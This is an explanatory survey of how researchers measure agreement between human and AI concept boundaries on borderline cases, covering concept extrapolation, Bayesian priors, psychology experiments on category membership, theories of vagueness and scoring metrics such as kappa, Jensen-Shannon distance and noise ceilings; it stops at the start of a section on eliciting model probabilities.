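# Measuring agreement between human and machine concept boundaries on ambiguous cases

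## Why test an AI system's concepts on doubtful cases?

A concept lets a person or a machine treat different things as instances of one kind. Anyone who has the concept of furniture will count chairs and tables as furniture, but not thunderstorms. A concept boundary separates what someone counts as an instance of the concept from what they don't. The boundary may be gradual. Few people, for example, could name the height at which a man becomes tall. AI systems also have concept boundaries, in the sense that they sort things. An image classifier gives a photograph one label rather than another, and a language model will answer yes or no when asked whether a rug is furniture. Researchers in psychology, machine learning and law have developed several ways to measure how closely AI systems' boundaries match people's.

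Clear cases reveal few differences between people's concepts. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, and lawyers have argued about them ever since. Two park keepers could agree about every car and still interpret the rule differently, which would become apparent only when they had to decide about something like a bicycle. The bicycle is a borderline case, an item about which competent people disagree, or change their own answer, although they know the relevant facts.

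The same gap exists between people and AI systems. Users instruct these systems in ordinary words, such as "harmful" or "private", and the systems apply those words to cases nobody labelled in advance.

### Extending a concept beyond its examples

Concept extrapolation means applying a concept learned in one range of situations to situations outside that range. The term comes largely from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, explains the problem through the concept of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Medical advances then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be up and about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would count heart transplant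 patients as dead and arrest their surgeons. Doctors and lawmakers redefined death in terms of the brain, and they would have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. Features that used to occur together no longer do, and the old label is no longer enough to decide what to do. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features and can therefore splinter. They give little argument for this, but the worry about AI depends only on the weaker claim that many important concepts can splinter as the concept of death can, which is hard to deny.

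Armstrong argues that collecting more examples does not help if they contain the same correlations. Suppose that in the training data every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. A classifier can then get a perfect score by telling white from green, and since colour is a simpler feature than an animal's shape, training will tend to find that solution first. The failure appears only when the classifier is shown a wolf on grass. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but in fact detected chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the AI players tended to ignore it and run to the right.

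More data would have fixed each of these cases, but Armstrong argues that it would not fix the next one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. A zero over a zero is labelled "zero", and a one over a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but Armstrong counts hundreds, because the upper left curve of either zero is enough to tell the two labels apart. Each feature gives a different way to classify images whose digits don't match, and a designer cannot know beforehand which features will stop occurring together. Armstrong therefore says that "you will never have perfect training data".

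The essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* makes the argument more general by separating a definition from what it calls a distinction. If a child has met only small black dogs, and no other small black objects, "small and black" perfectly distinguishes dogs from everything else the child has met. Elsewhere, the same distinction includes small black rocks and excludes white poodles. A child who learned what a dog is and a child who learned only the distinction would pass the same tests at home but classify these new cases differently. The order of experience can matter too. A learner who next meets wolves and Saint Bernards might include both in the concept, and from there arrive at a category of dogs and wolves that they would never have reached directly.

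The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, put to Armstrong a version of the obvious objection that if examples never settle a concept, any concept could flip at any moment. Filan wants a high bank balance, but perhaps he "really" wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. All the evidence so far fits both descriptions. Armstrong accepted that splintering in this sense happens constantly and that the space of possible extensions is huge and growing. He proposed ignoring extensions that flip for no reason, unless a person's behaviour gives some sign of the flip. That seems right as practical advice, but it also implies that something other than the examples must rule out the silly extension, because the examples fit it as well as the sensible one.

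### Two learners and a bicycle

That extra ingredient is the concept prior: the weight a learner gives to different possible meanings of a concept before it sees examples, or where the examples do not decide. Bayesian models of learning make it explicit. A learner starts with a set of candidate rules and a prior probability for each. For each rule it works out the likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if the rule were correct. Bayes' rule combines the two:

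P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the rules)

The result is the rule's posterior probability. To classify a new item, the learner averages the classifications from all the rules, weighting each by its rule's posterior probability.

Suppose a teacher shows a learner cars, trucks and buses and calls them all vehicles. The learner considers a broad rule, that a vehicle is anything that carries people or goods, and a narrow rule, that it must also be motorized. For now, let the likelihood be 1 if a rule fits the examples and 0 if it doesn't. Both rules fit every example, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior equals the prior, no matter how many more trucks the teacher shows.

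Suppose one learner, Ann, starts with a probability of 0.8 on the broad rule and 0.2 on the narrow one, while another, Ben, starts with 0.2 and 0.8. Both rules count every car, truck and bus as a vehicle, so Ann and Ben agree about these with complete confidence, and no clear case can reveal their different starting probabilities. A bicycle can, because it satisfies the broad rule but not the narrow one. For Ann, the probability that it is a vehicle is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For Ben, it is 0.2.

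The assumption about likelihood matters, though. Many models of human learning include the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) describes this as the idea that hypotheses covering fewer objects should contribute more to generalization. If the teacher draws examples at random from the concept, a narrow rule makes each particular example more probable. If the broad rule covers twenty kinds of thing and the narrow rule ten, each example is twice as probable under the narrow rule, and three examples favour it by a factor of eight. Ann's probability for the bicycle drops from 0.8 to about 0.33, and Ben's from 0.2 to about 0.03. After ten examples both are below 0.01. So clear cases can shrink the disagreement, provided the learner takes them for a random sample of the concept. A learner who gets labels for whatever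 objects come along has no such reason to favour the narrow rule.

After three examples, Ann and Ben would both answer "no" if asked whether a bicycle is a vehicle, even though her probability is about ten times his. A test that records only yes or no would miss this difference.

People and language models seem to differ in this way, at least on a small scale. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the same concept. They took existing human answers for 255 sets of examples and asked o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same questions. They compared both sets of answers with those of a Bayesian model whose candidate concepts were arithmetic rules, such as even numbers or primes, and intervals, such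 as the numbers from 20 to 30.

People and the language model differed most when the examples left the most room for doubt. Given a single number, people also guessed nearby numbers and numbers that fit a rule it might illustrate, such as multiples of five, while the model mostly stuck to the number itself. With four examples, the model's answers were about as close to the Bayesian benchmark as people's were. When Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the benchmark to each group, the best prior weight on arithmetical rules, as opposed to intervals, was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini.

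Their further tests suggest that the prior does not explain the whole gap. They measured misfit on a scale from 0, for identical patterns of answers, to 1. A variant of the Bayesian model that drops the prior and picks the concept with the highest likelihood fitted o1-mini best of all, with a misfit of 0.42, and fitted people worst, at 0.66. This also accounts for the behaviour on single numbers. If the only example is 10, the concept that makes it most probable contains only 10. People seem to average over many candidate concepts, while the model's answers look more like the result of picking one. A doubtful case can thus show that two learners differ without showing whether they differ in their priors or in how they use them.

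It is unclear how well this carries over to newer systems. The other models Bazigaran and Sohn tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave less structured answers than o1-mini, and all of them are now several generations old. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested a variant of the standard model without the size principle, using the same fits-or-misfits likelihood as the first version of the bicycle example. It matched people about as well as the standard model (0.33 against 0.36). Peterson and Griffiths, however, found broad support for the principle across a varied collection of datasets.

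Researchers can also estimate a prior from human behaviour and build it into a system. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a program that uses a language model to propose concepts in plain English, then reweights them using a prior and a likelihood. Tuning the prior to human judgements made the program a better model of how people generalize and also raised its average accuracy on concept-learning tasks.

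Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network. The counterpart is its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The UK's AI Security Institute includes the effect of these biases on generalization in its alignment research agenda. Its page *Learning Theory* warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.

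### Doubtful cases and novel cases

In the story of Ann and Ben, the bicycle was both doubtful, because people disagree about whether bicycles are vehicles, and novel, because the learners had never seen one. These properties are easy to confuse, but outside toy examples a case often has one without the other. Doubtfulness depends on people, whereas novelty depends on what the system has encountered before. A case can therefore be doubtful, novel, both or neither.

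| | Familiar to the system | Novel to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to people | Is a kitchen chair furniture? | Is a car still a car in a colour absent from the training data? |
| Doubtful to people | Is a rug furniture? | Is a patient dead if future doctors could rebuild the patient's brain? |

Both properties come in degrees. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a continuum from a repainted car to a complete change in the system's picture of the world.

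A rug is a doubtful case of furniture, but a familiar one. Any large language model has been trained on a lot of text about rugs, including shop catalogues that list them with the furniture and insurance forms that do not. If a model's answers about rugs divide the way people's do, it may have learned how people talk about rugs. That is useful, but it is not concept extrapolation, which concerns novel cases.

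That column contains two different dangers. The wolf on grass belongs in the upper cell because no person hesitates over it and the classifier gets it wrong. A test made up only of items that divide people would never include it. Items in the lower cell may have no settled answer. Armstrong's example is temperature, which has at least two legitimate successor concepts, one in physics and one in the study of how warmth feels. A system could fail here by choosing one with full confidence when people, on reflection, would want to keep both.

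Researchers probe concept boundaries in three main ways. In odd-one-out tasks, people and models see three items at a time and pick the one least like the other two. Many such choices show which items each treats as similar. Researchers also ask whether borderline items belong to a category and compare the spread of answers. For example, in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 respondents to an earlier survey about what counts as a vehicle. Other researchers create images that fall between two categories, or images that two models confidently classify differently.

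Agreement on tests like these narrows down the rules a system might be following, but it can still leave many possible. A third learner, Cass, also saw only cars, trucks and buses. She puts 0.8 on a rule that Ann and Ben never considered, that a vehicle is anything on wheels that carries people or goods, and 0.2 on the narrow, motorized rule. In the version of the example where rules simply fit or fail, Cass gives the bicycle a probability of 0.8, exactly as Ann does. But Ann gives a canoe 0.8, while Cass gives it 0. A tester who had stopped at the bicycle would have recorded perfect agreement on a doubtful case. More test items might have revealed the difference, but someone has to think of them, and the cases that matter most for safety may be ones that nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore unclear how far success on doubtful cases justifies trust in what a system will do with novel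 ones.

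## How do people judge borderline cases?

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students judged all 540 pairs again a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. Psychologists still reanalyse these answers, and other researchers have since used them to test language models.

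Students asked whether items belonged to a category agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, when the item was highly typical of the category or unrelated to it. For example, they agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed more, and changed their own answers more, about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* reports that students changed their answers up to 22% of the time on questions like whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil.

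Psychologists measure disagreement between people as the share of answers that go against the majority, which cannot exceed 50%. It peaked at about 35% for items in the middle of the typicality scale. *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) found the same peak among students in Chicago, using a shorter list of 192 items. On a retest three to four weeks later, about 82% of the answers to mid-scale items stayed the same, compared with 90% for the whole list.

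Together, these rates give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement lasts. Suppose 65% of answers about an item are "yes". If every student answered at random, with a 65% chance of saying "yes" each time, students would change their answers on 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%, of retests. If every student had a fixed opinion, no answers would change. In Chicago, students changed about 18% of their answers. Half of that, 0.09, is the variance within individuals, and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. So roughly 40% of the variation came from students wavering and 60% from differences between students that lasted at least a few weeks.

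This is only an estimate. It combines averages over many items, and students who remembered their first answers would seem more consistent than they were, although the experimenters told them to judge afresh. But it does show that a 65–35 split can result from quite different behaviour. The wavering also contributes to the noise ceiling, the limit that human variation puts on how well any predictor can do.

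### Typicality and the chance of a "yes"

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used the Princeton data to test an explanation of why some items get mixed answers. The explanation is that people compare an item with a prototype, a mental summary of the category's typical features, and say "yes" if the resemblance passes a threshold. Both the prototype and the threshold can shift from one occasion to the next, so answers vary for items near the threshold. The share of "yes" answers should therefore stay near zero for unrelated items, rise through the middle of the typicality scale, and level off near one.

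Hampton analysed 482 items in 17 categories. After a correction for differences between the category lists, the curve that fitted best was

P(yes) = Φ(0.57 × typicality − 2.91)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. An item with a corrected typicality of 3 has about a 12% chance of a "yes". At 5 the chance is about 48%, and at 7 about 86%.

The curve accounted for 86% of the variation in the share of "yes" answers. Some of that success came cheaply, since the lists included items like "car" under animals. Hampton therefore looked separately at the 324 items that got between 5% and 95% "yes" answers, and there the predictions still correlated with the real shares at 0.85. (That two thirds of the items fell in this range says little about how common borderline cases are in ordinary life, because McCloskey and Glucksberg had put many doubtful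 items on their lists.)

Thirty-six items fell far from the curve. People called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often. People seem to give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality than when they decide on membership. Fever is strongly associated with disease, and orange juice with fruit, which probably raised their typicality ratings without persuading people that they were members. Hampton asked twenty more students about all the items, and their answers supported these explanations.

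The follow-up also showed that some of the disagreement came from missing knowledge. For sharks, stingrays and seahorses, some students ticked "only technically" a fish and others "technically not" a fish. These students may have believed that biology settles the question but not known the answer. Such animals are not borderline cases in the strict sense, because people who knew the biology might well agree. Other items that did not fit the curve, such as the single-celled euglena, were probably unfamiliar. A split vote can therefore result from voters' unfamiliarity with an item, even if informed people would have no doubt about it.

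### Does context remove the doubt?

Perhaps the question doesn't say enough about what the classification is for. Someone choosing the look of a living room may count a television as furniture, while someone planning the electrical outlets may not. If each student imagined a different purpose, much of the disagreement would be an artefact of the experiment.

Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested whether context affects how people judge borderline cases, using three groups of twenty students. One group got no context, and another got practical stories, such as designing a stock list for a department store so that staff could find things under "furniture". The third got technical or legal stories, such as advising a government agency on which crops a vegetable regulation should cover. Disagreement averaged 18.6% without a story, 17.1% with a practical one and 18.0% with a technical one. The share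 of answers that stayed the same on retest was 90%, 91% and 89%, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a five-point drop in disagreement.

The students may not have taken the stories seriously, so Hampton and colleagues repeated the experiment with forty new students, who had to explain each story aloud and discuss for a minute how they would decide. Disagreement stayed at 17% in the practical group and rose to 21% in the technical group. On this evidence, reminding Hart's two park keepers that the vehicle ban is a serious legal matter would not make them more likely to agree about bicycles.

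Context did reduce disagreement in one case. Students who sorted tools for the department store seem to have pictured the store's actual departments, and their disagreement fell to 17%, against 20% or more in the other two groups. Hampton and colleagues also describe unpublished experiments by Braisby and Franks, who asked when it is appropriate to use the word "egg". People who took a sculptor's perspective gave more weight to appearance than people who took a biologist's, and appearance favours calling a chocolate Easter egg an egg. Context can evidently move a boundary when it brings particular features or a familiar arrangement to mind, but a general statement of purpose had little effect.

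### Sources of disagreement

A split vote can have at least five sources, and they call for different behaviour from a model.

| Source | Example | What would reduce the disagreement | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor evidence | A blurred photograph of a dog or a wolf | A sharper photograph | Be unsure about the blurred photograph only |
| A word with two senses | Is a bat an animal? | Saying which sense is meant | Use the context, or ask |
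| A vague boundary | Is a rug furniture? | A decision about where to draw the line | Reproduce the doubt |
| Lasting differences between people | Is chess a sport? | Knowing who is answering | Reproduce the range of views |
| Inattention | Someone ticks "no" for a chair | Asking again | Ignore it |

The last column is for models that have to apply a concept. A model that instead stands in for survey respondents, as GPT-4o did in Kruse's study of vehicles, should arguably reproduce their careless answers too.

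Vague boundaries and lasting differences between people are hard to distinguish, because people can differ over a vague word in two ways. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* notes that philosophers and psychologists usually attribute vagueness to different cut-offs. Two people might rank household objects in the same order, from chair to rug to door mat, but stop applying the word at different points. Or they might use different criteria, and so rank the objects differently. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* treats both as recognized sources of individual differences. The pattern of answers can help distinguish them. If only the cut-offs differ, the stricter person accepts nothing that the more lenient one rejects, whereas if the criteria differ, each may accept something that the other rejects.

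Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, describe an analysis by Verheyen and Storms in which people fell into two groups over the word "sport". People in one group accepted chess, billiards and darts as sports about 80% of the time, but hiking only 40% of the time. The other group showed the reverse pattern. If the groups were equal in size and exact mirror images, a model that gave each activity a 60% chance of being a sport would match the overall average but not the answers of either group.

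One person's criteria can also change. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had sixty students judge 132 pairs twice. Using a statistical model, they attributed several of the changed answers to students who had switched criteria between sessions. A person who changes an answer may therefore be applying a different boundary rather than wavering over the same one.

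People seem largely unaware that their concepts differ. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used similarity ratings and feature judgements to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Their participants tended to assume, wrongly, that other people shared their variant. A developer who labels borderline cases without other annotators could easily make the same mistake.

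People can also agree about cases without agreeing about reasons. Hampton and Passanisi asked people how typical items were of a category and how important features were to it. Each person's answers to both questions were fairly stable over time. But across five samples, people who gave similar answers about items were not especially likely to give similar answers about features. Many real people may, like Ann and Cass with the bicycle, agree about a case for different reasons.

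Inattention probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. Careless answers should turn up for clear items such as chairs and cucumbers as well as for borderline ones such as bookends, but people were nearly unanimous about the clear items. Hampton allowed for lapses of concentration by setting aside items with less than 5% "yes" answers, a cutoff far below the 35% dissent in the middle of the scale. Harder questions may cause more lapses, but the extra lapses are unlikely to account for most of that gap.

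### What would it mean to agree with people?

The answer depends partly on what vagueness is. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) illustrates the difficulty with a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle. A man one metre tall is not tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre to the height of a man who is not tall cannot make him tall. Repeating that step ten thousand times leads to the conclusion that a two-metre man is not tall.

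Epistemicists reply that one of the steps in the sorites argument is false. They hold that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, but nobody can find out what it is. By the same reasoning, a rug either is furniture or is not, and some people are wrong about it. A model could copy a 60–40 split in people's judgments exactly without getting any closer to the truth. On this view, the split would matter only as evidence of where the boundary lies and as a reason for the model to be unsure.

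Supervaluationists think that ordinary usage permits many sharp boundaries for a word like "tall" and doesn't settle which is correct. "He is tall" is true if it is true on every admissible boundary, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, a model that agreed with people would have to leave open the same cases that usage leaves open. Its judgments would also have to be consistent across cases, since if a man of 1.80 metres is tall on an admissible boundary, so is a man of 1.81 metres.

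People's answers about different borderline items can be loosely connected. Hampton and Passanisi cite a study in which people tended to count both roller skates and skateboards as vehicles, or neither. Suppose half of all people accept both and half reject both. A model that decided each item by a separate coin toss would match the proportion of people who accept each item, but half the time it would accept exactly one of the two, which none of these people would do. Scoring each item separately would not reveal this error.

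According to the remaining account, membership comes in degrees, so a rug might be furniture to degree 0.6. Hampton defends a version in which resemblance to a prototype determines both typicality and degree of membership. Critics had objected that robins and penguins are equally birds, although robins are more typical. Hampton answers that membership levels off at 1 once the resemblance is strong enough, while typicality can keep rising. He measures degree of membership by the share of "yes" answers, so a machine would agree with people if it matched that share.

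A 60% share of "yes" answers could mean that everyone thinks a rug is more or less furniture, or that 60% of people are sure it is and 40% are sure it isn't. In Hampton, Dubois and Yeh's last experiment, forty students could put each item in a box marked "not at all", a box marked "completely", or one of seven boxes in between. Even for items in the middle of the typicality scale, they chose an in-between box only 25% to 30% of the time. A model that called a rug "60% furniture" could therefore match the population's split while giving an answer that few individuals would give.

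## How is agreement scored when people disagree?

Suppose a researcher asks ten people whether a rug is furniture, and six say yes. The human label distribution, the share of people who give each answer, is then 60% "yes" and 40% "no". Given the same question, model A answers "yes" with probability 0.6, model B with 0.99 and model C with 0.4. The usual measures of agreement rank these three models in four different orders, so a claim that a model "agrees with people" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

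### Scoring single answers

Majority-label agreement, the simplest measure, counts how often a model's most probable answer is the one most people gave. On the rug, A and B match the majority, but C does not.

This treats all misses alike, although missing a 6–4 vote is a smaller failure than missing a 10–0 vote. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each miss a cost that grows with the margin of the vote:

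cost = |ln((yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1))|

The penalty is 0.34 for a miss on the rug and 2.40 for a miss on a unanimous vote of ten, about seven times as much. Kang and Mussmann tried this weighting on online comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. A simple classifier got 5.3% of the comments wrong but received only 1.8% of the possible penalty, because most of its errors were on comments the raters disagreed about. The weighted score still can't distinguish A from B, since both end up with the majority's answer.

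Another approach compares the model with individual people. If a share p of people say "yes" and the model says "yes" with probability q, one answer from the model matches one randomly chosen person with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

This comes to 0.52 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.48 for C. B scores highest because it almost always gives the more popular answer, and A scores lower than B because it reproduces the disagreement among people.

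Raw agreement also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose a person and a model each sort 100 household objects and agree on 80. If each says "furniture" half the time, they would agree on about 50 objects by luck. If each says it 90% of the time, luck alone would produce agreement on 82, and 80 is no achievement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

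Expected agreement is how often two answerers would agree if they answered independently, each using each label as often as they actually do. In the even case κ is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, and in the lopsided case it is about −0.1.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the same formula to mistakes and called the result error consistency. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, to test whether people and image classifiers failed on the same pictures. Correcting for chance matters a good deal here because, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent.

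In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa (κ), when both parties use the labels equally often, as the share of answers one party would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A κ of 0.6 is the agreement we would expect if the model had copied 60 of the person's 100 answers and matched half of the other 40 by chance.

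This reading fails when the two use the labels at different rates, because κ then has a lower maximum. If a person calls 50 of 100 objects "furniture" and a model calls 80 of them that, they can agree on at most 70, so κ cannot exceed 0.4. Error consistency has the same problem when accuracies differ, and a model can score as less human because it makes fewer mistakes. The estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in one influential benchmark. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those models usually train on, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Readers should probably ignore differences of a few hundredths between models unless the test was very large.

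Error consistency can be measured on photographs of known objects because each has a correct answer, but a borderline case such as the rug has none. A researcher could treat the majority's answer as correct, but that would count the four people who said "no" as mistaken. Ordinary kappa, calculated on the answers themselves, makes more sense for borderline members of a category.

### Scoring whole distributions

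The total variation distance compares the shares directly:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for that answer. With only two answers, the score is the gap between the share of people who say "yes" and the model's probability for "yes", so A scores 0, B scores 0.39 and C scores 0.2.

Many studies use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, which is built on entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the answers, in bits:

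H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It runs, for two answers, from 0 when one answer has all the probability to 1 when the split is even. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the entropy of the average distribution, m = (p + q) ÷ 2, with the average of the two entropies:

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½ × (H(p) + H(q))

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. A scores 0, B 0.45 and C 0.17, the same order as before. The distance can differ from total variation near certainty. Moving from 50% to 60% and from 90% to 100% both give a total variation of 0.1, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.09 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, so B's score could appear as either 0.21 or 0.45.

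Researchers also use entropy as a separate measure. They compute the entropy of people's answers and of the model's answers for each item, then check whether the two are correlated across items. In the rug example, people's answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, as do those of A and C, while B's have 0.08. Entropy is the same for a 60–40 split as for a 40–60 split, so it doesn't show which answer a model favors. A model that matched people's proportions but swapped "yes" and "no" on every item would still get a perfect correlation.

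*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance p × (1 − p), which has the same symmetry. It also points out that correlation can miss how much people disagree. If 40% and 50% of people say "yes" to two items and a model gives 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect although the model badly understates the disagreement. The paper therefore reports a distance as well. Distance alone isn't enough, because a model may be close to the human shares on average and still misjudge which items divide people most.

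| Measure | A (0.6) | B (0.99) | C (0.4) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | yes | yes | no | A and B, then C |
| Chance of matching a random person | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | B, A, C |
| Entropy (people: 0.97 bits) | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 | A and C, then B |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.39 | 0.20 | A, C, B |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0 | 0.45 | 0.17 | A, C, B |

B is the better model for a system that must act on a yes or no, because it does what most people want. C is better for a system that is supposed to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, because it would send the rug for review and B would not.

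Training can push a real model towards B. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Training a 7-billion-parameter language model on the majority labels raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, but its Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers worsened from 0.38 to 0.48. Training it on the full distributions, with extra weight on the most disputed pairs, reduced the distance to 0.18 and raised accuracy to 0.77. Accuracy and distance can therefore improve together, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

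### Where the boundary lies and how sharp it is

Some tests use a graded series, such as ten images that change step by step from a dog into a wolf. Researchers can then fit a logistic curve to the share of "wolf" answers at each step x:

P(wolf) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

The boundary position b is the step at which answers split evenly, and the slope k is how sharply they change there. Suppose people's curve has b = 5 and k = 1. A model with b = 7 and the same slope has its boundary two steps later, so it labels the image at step 5 a wolf 12% of the time, compared with 50% for people. A model with b = 5 and k = 5 has the same boundary position as people but a much sharper change there, so it labels the image at step 4 a wolf less than 1% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

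Hampton's curve for category membership against typicality is closely related to the logistic function, and its boundary is at about 5.1 on the typicality scale.

If ten people each switch abruptly from "dog" to "wolf" but at different steps, the group's curve will still rise gently. A model with a steep curve might then switch as abruptly as each person does but fail to match the group's curve.

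### The noise ceiling

Because people disagree, even the best possible predictor can only score up to a limit, called the noise ceiling. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) used it in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* when comparing tables of pairwise similarities, and other researchers have since applied it to category judgments.

The usual way to estimate the ceiling is to set aside one person's answers, average everyone else's, and score that average as if it were a model's prediction of the answers set aside. Repeating this for each person and averaging the scores gives a lower bound on the ceiling, because the average of a few dozen people is a noisy version of the average of everyone. For an upper bound, *Controversial stimuli* (2019), an experiment on image recognition, searched for the one response pattern that best fits all the participants, including the one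 being predicted. A model that scores between the bounds may be perfect, or it may have faults that the data are too noisy to show. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that finding them would take more data.

Agreement between individuals is a different and usually lower figure, and confusing the two leads to claims of superhuman performance. In the rug example, the ten people form 45 pairs, of which 21 (47%) agree. The majority of the other nine says "yes" whichever person is left out, and six of the ten said "yes", so a predictor that always gives the majority's answer scores 60%. That is 13 points above the typical person but only equal to the ceiling, and the predictor's answer contains no information about who disagrees or how many.

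The gap can be much wider when the target is an average rating. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest possible correlation with an average of n noisy measurements as

√(S ÷ (S + N ÷ n))

where S is the variance due to real differences between items and N is the noise variance of one measurement. Suppose N is four times S, and 17 people rate each item. A perfect model would correlate at 0.90 with the average rating. One person would correlate at only 0.40 with the average of the other 16, because that person's quirks are still in the score. A model at 0.6 would look superhuman and be a long way from perfect.

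Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both benchmarks, which is good practice. About 17 people and 16 language models rated how likely someone would be to describe a woman, for example, as having "a chiseled jawline". For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human rating clustered around or above the typical rater's correlation. They describe the overall alignment as moderate, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.67.

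Estimated ceilings can also be too low. Maier and colleagues worked out what four common estimators should give for brain recordings, and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings. In the rating example, for instance, leaving one person out gives an estimate of 0.40, but a perfect model would correlate with a single person at 0.45. If judgments behave like recordings in this respect, models will tend to look closer to the human limit than they are.

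A model can reach the agreement ceiling for a group without reproducing the judgments of the individuals in it. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had models rate how related pairs of words were, sometimes under different names to simulate different participants. GPT-4o came closest to the human ratings, but no model captured how much people's ratings varied, and no model matched any individual more than moderately.

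A low score on disputed items may reflect the items rather than the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with a held-out human coder and found that agreement fell sharply on texts that divided the other coders. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because no answer can match more than half of the people on a text that splits them evenly.

### How many people are enough?

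The human shares are estimates too. If n people answer and a share p says "yes", the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). For a 6–4 vote it is √(0.24 ÷ 10), or about 0.15, so the 95% margin is roughly 0.3 either way. If only 40% of the whole population called rugs furniture, a sample of ten people would include six or more "yes" answers about one time in six. So Model C, which looked wrong about the rug, might be exactly right. Getting the margin down to 0.1 takes about 100 people per item.

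Averaging over many items does not fully solve the problem. Errors in the human shares can cancel out when the shares are averaged, but a distance counts every error as positive. If the true share is 60%, a model that gives exactly 0.6 has an expected total variation distance of 0.17 from the votes of five people, 0.12 from ten and 0.04 from 100. An average distance of 0.15 would therefore rule out a perfect model if each item had 100 raters, but not if it had five, and many datasets have only three to five.

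### Getting a distribution out of a language model

Models A, B and C came with their probabilities attached. With a real language model, a researcher has to choose how to obtain them.

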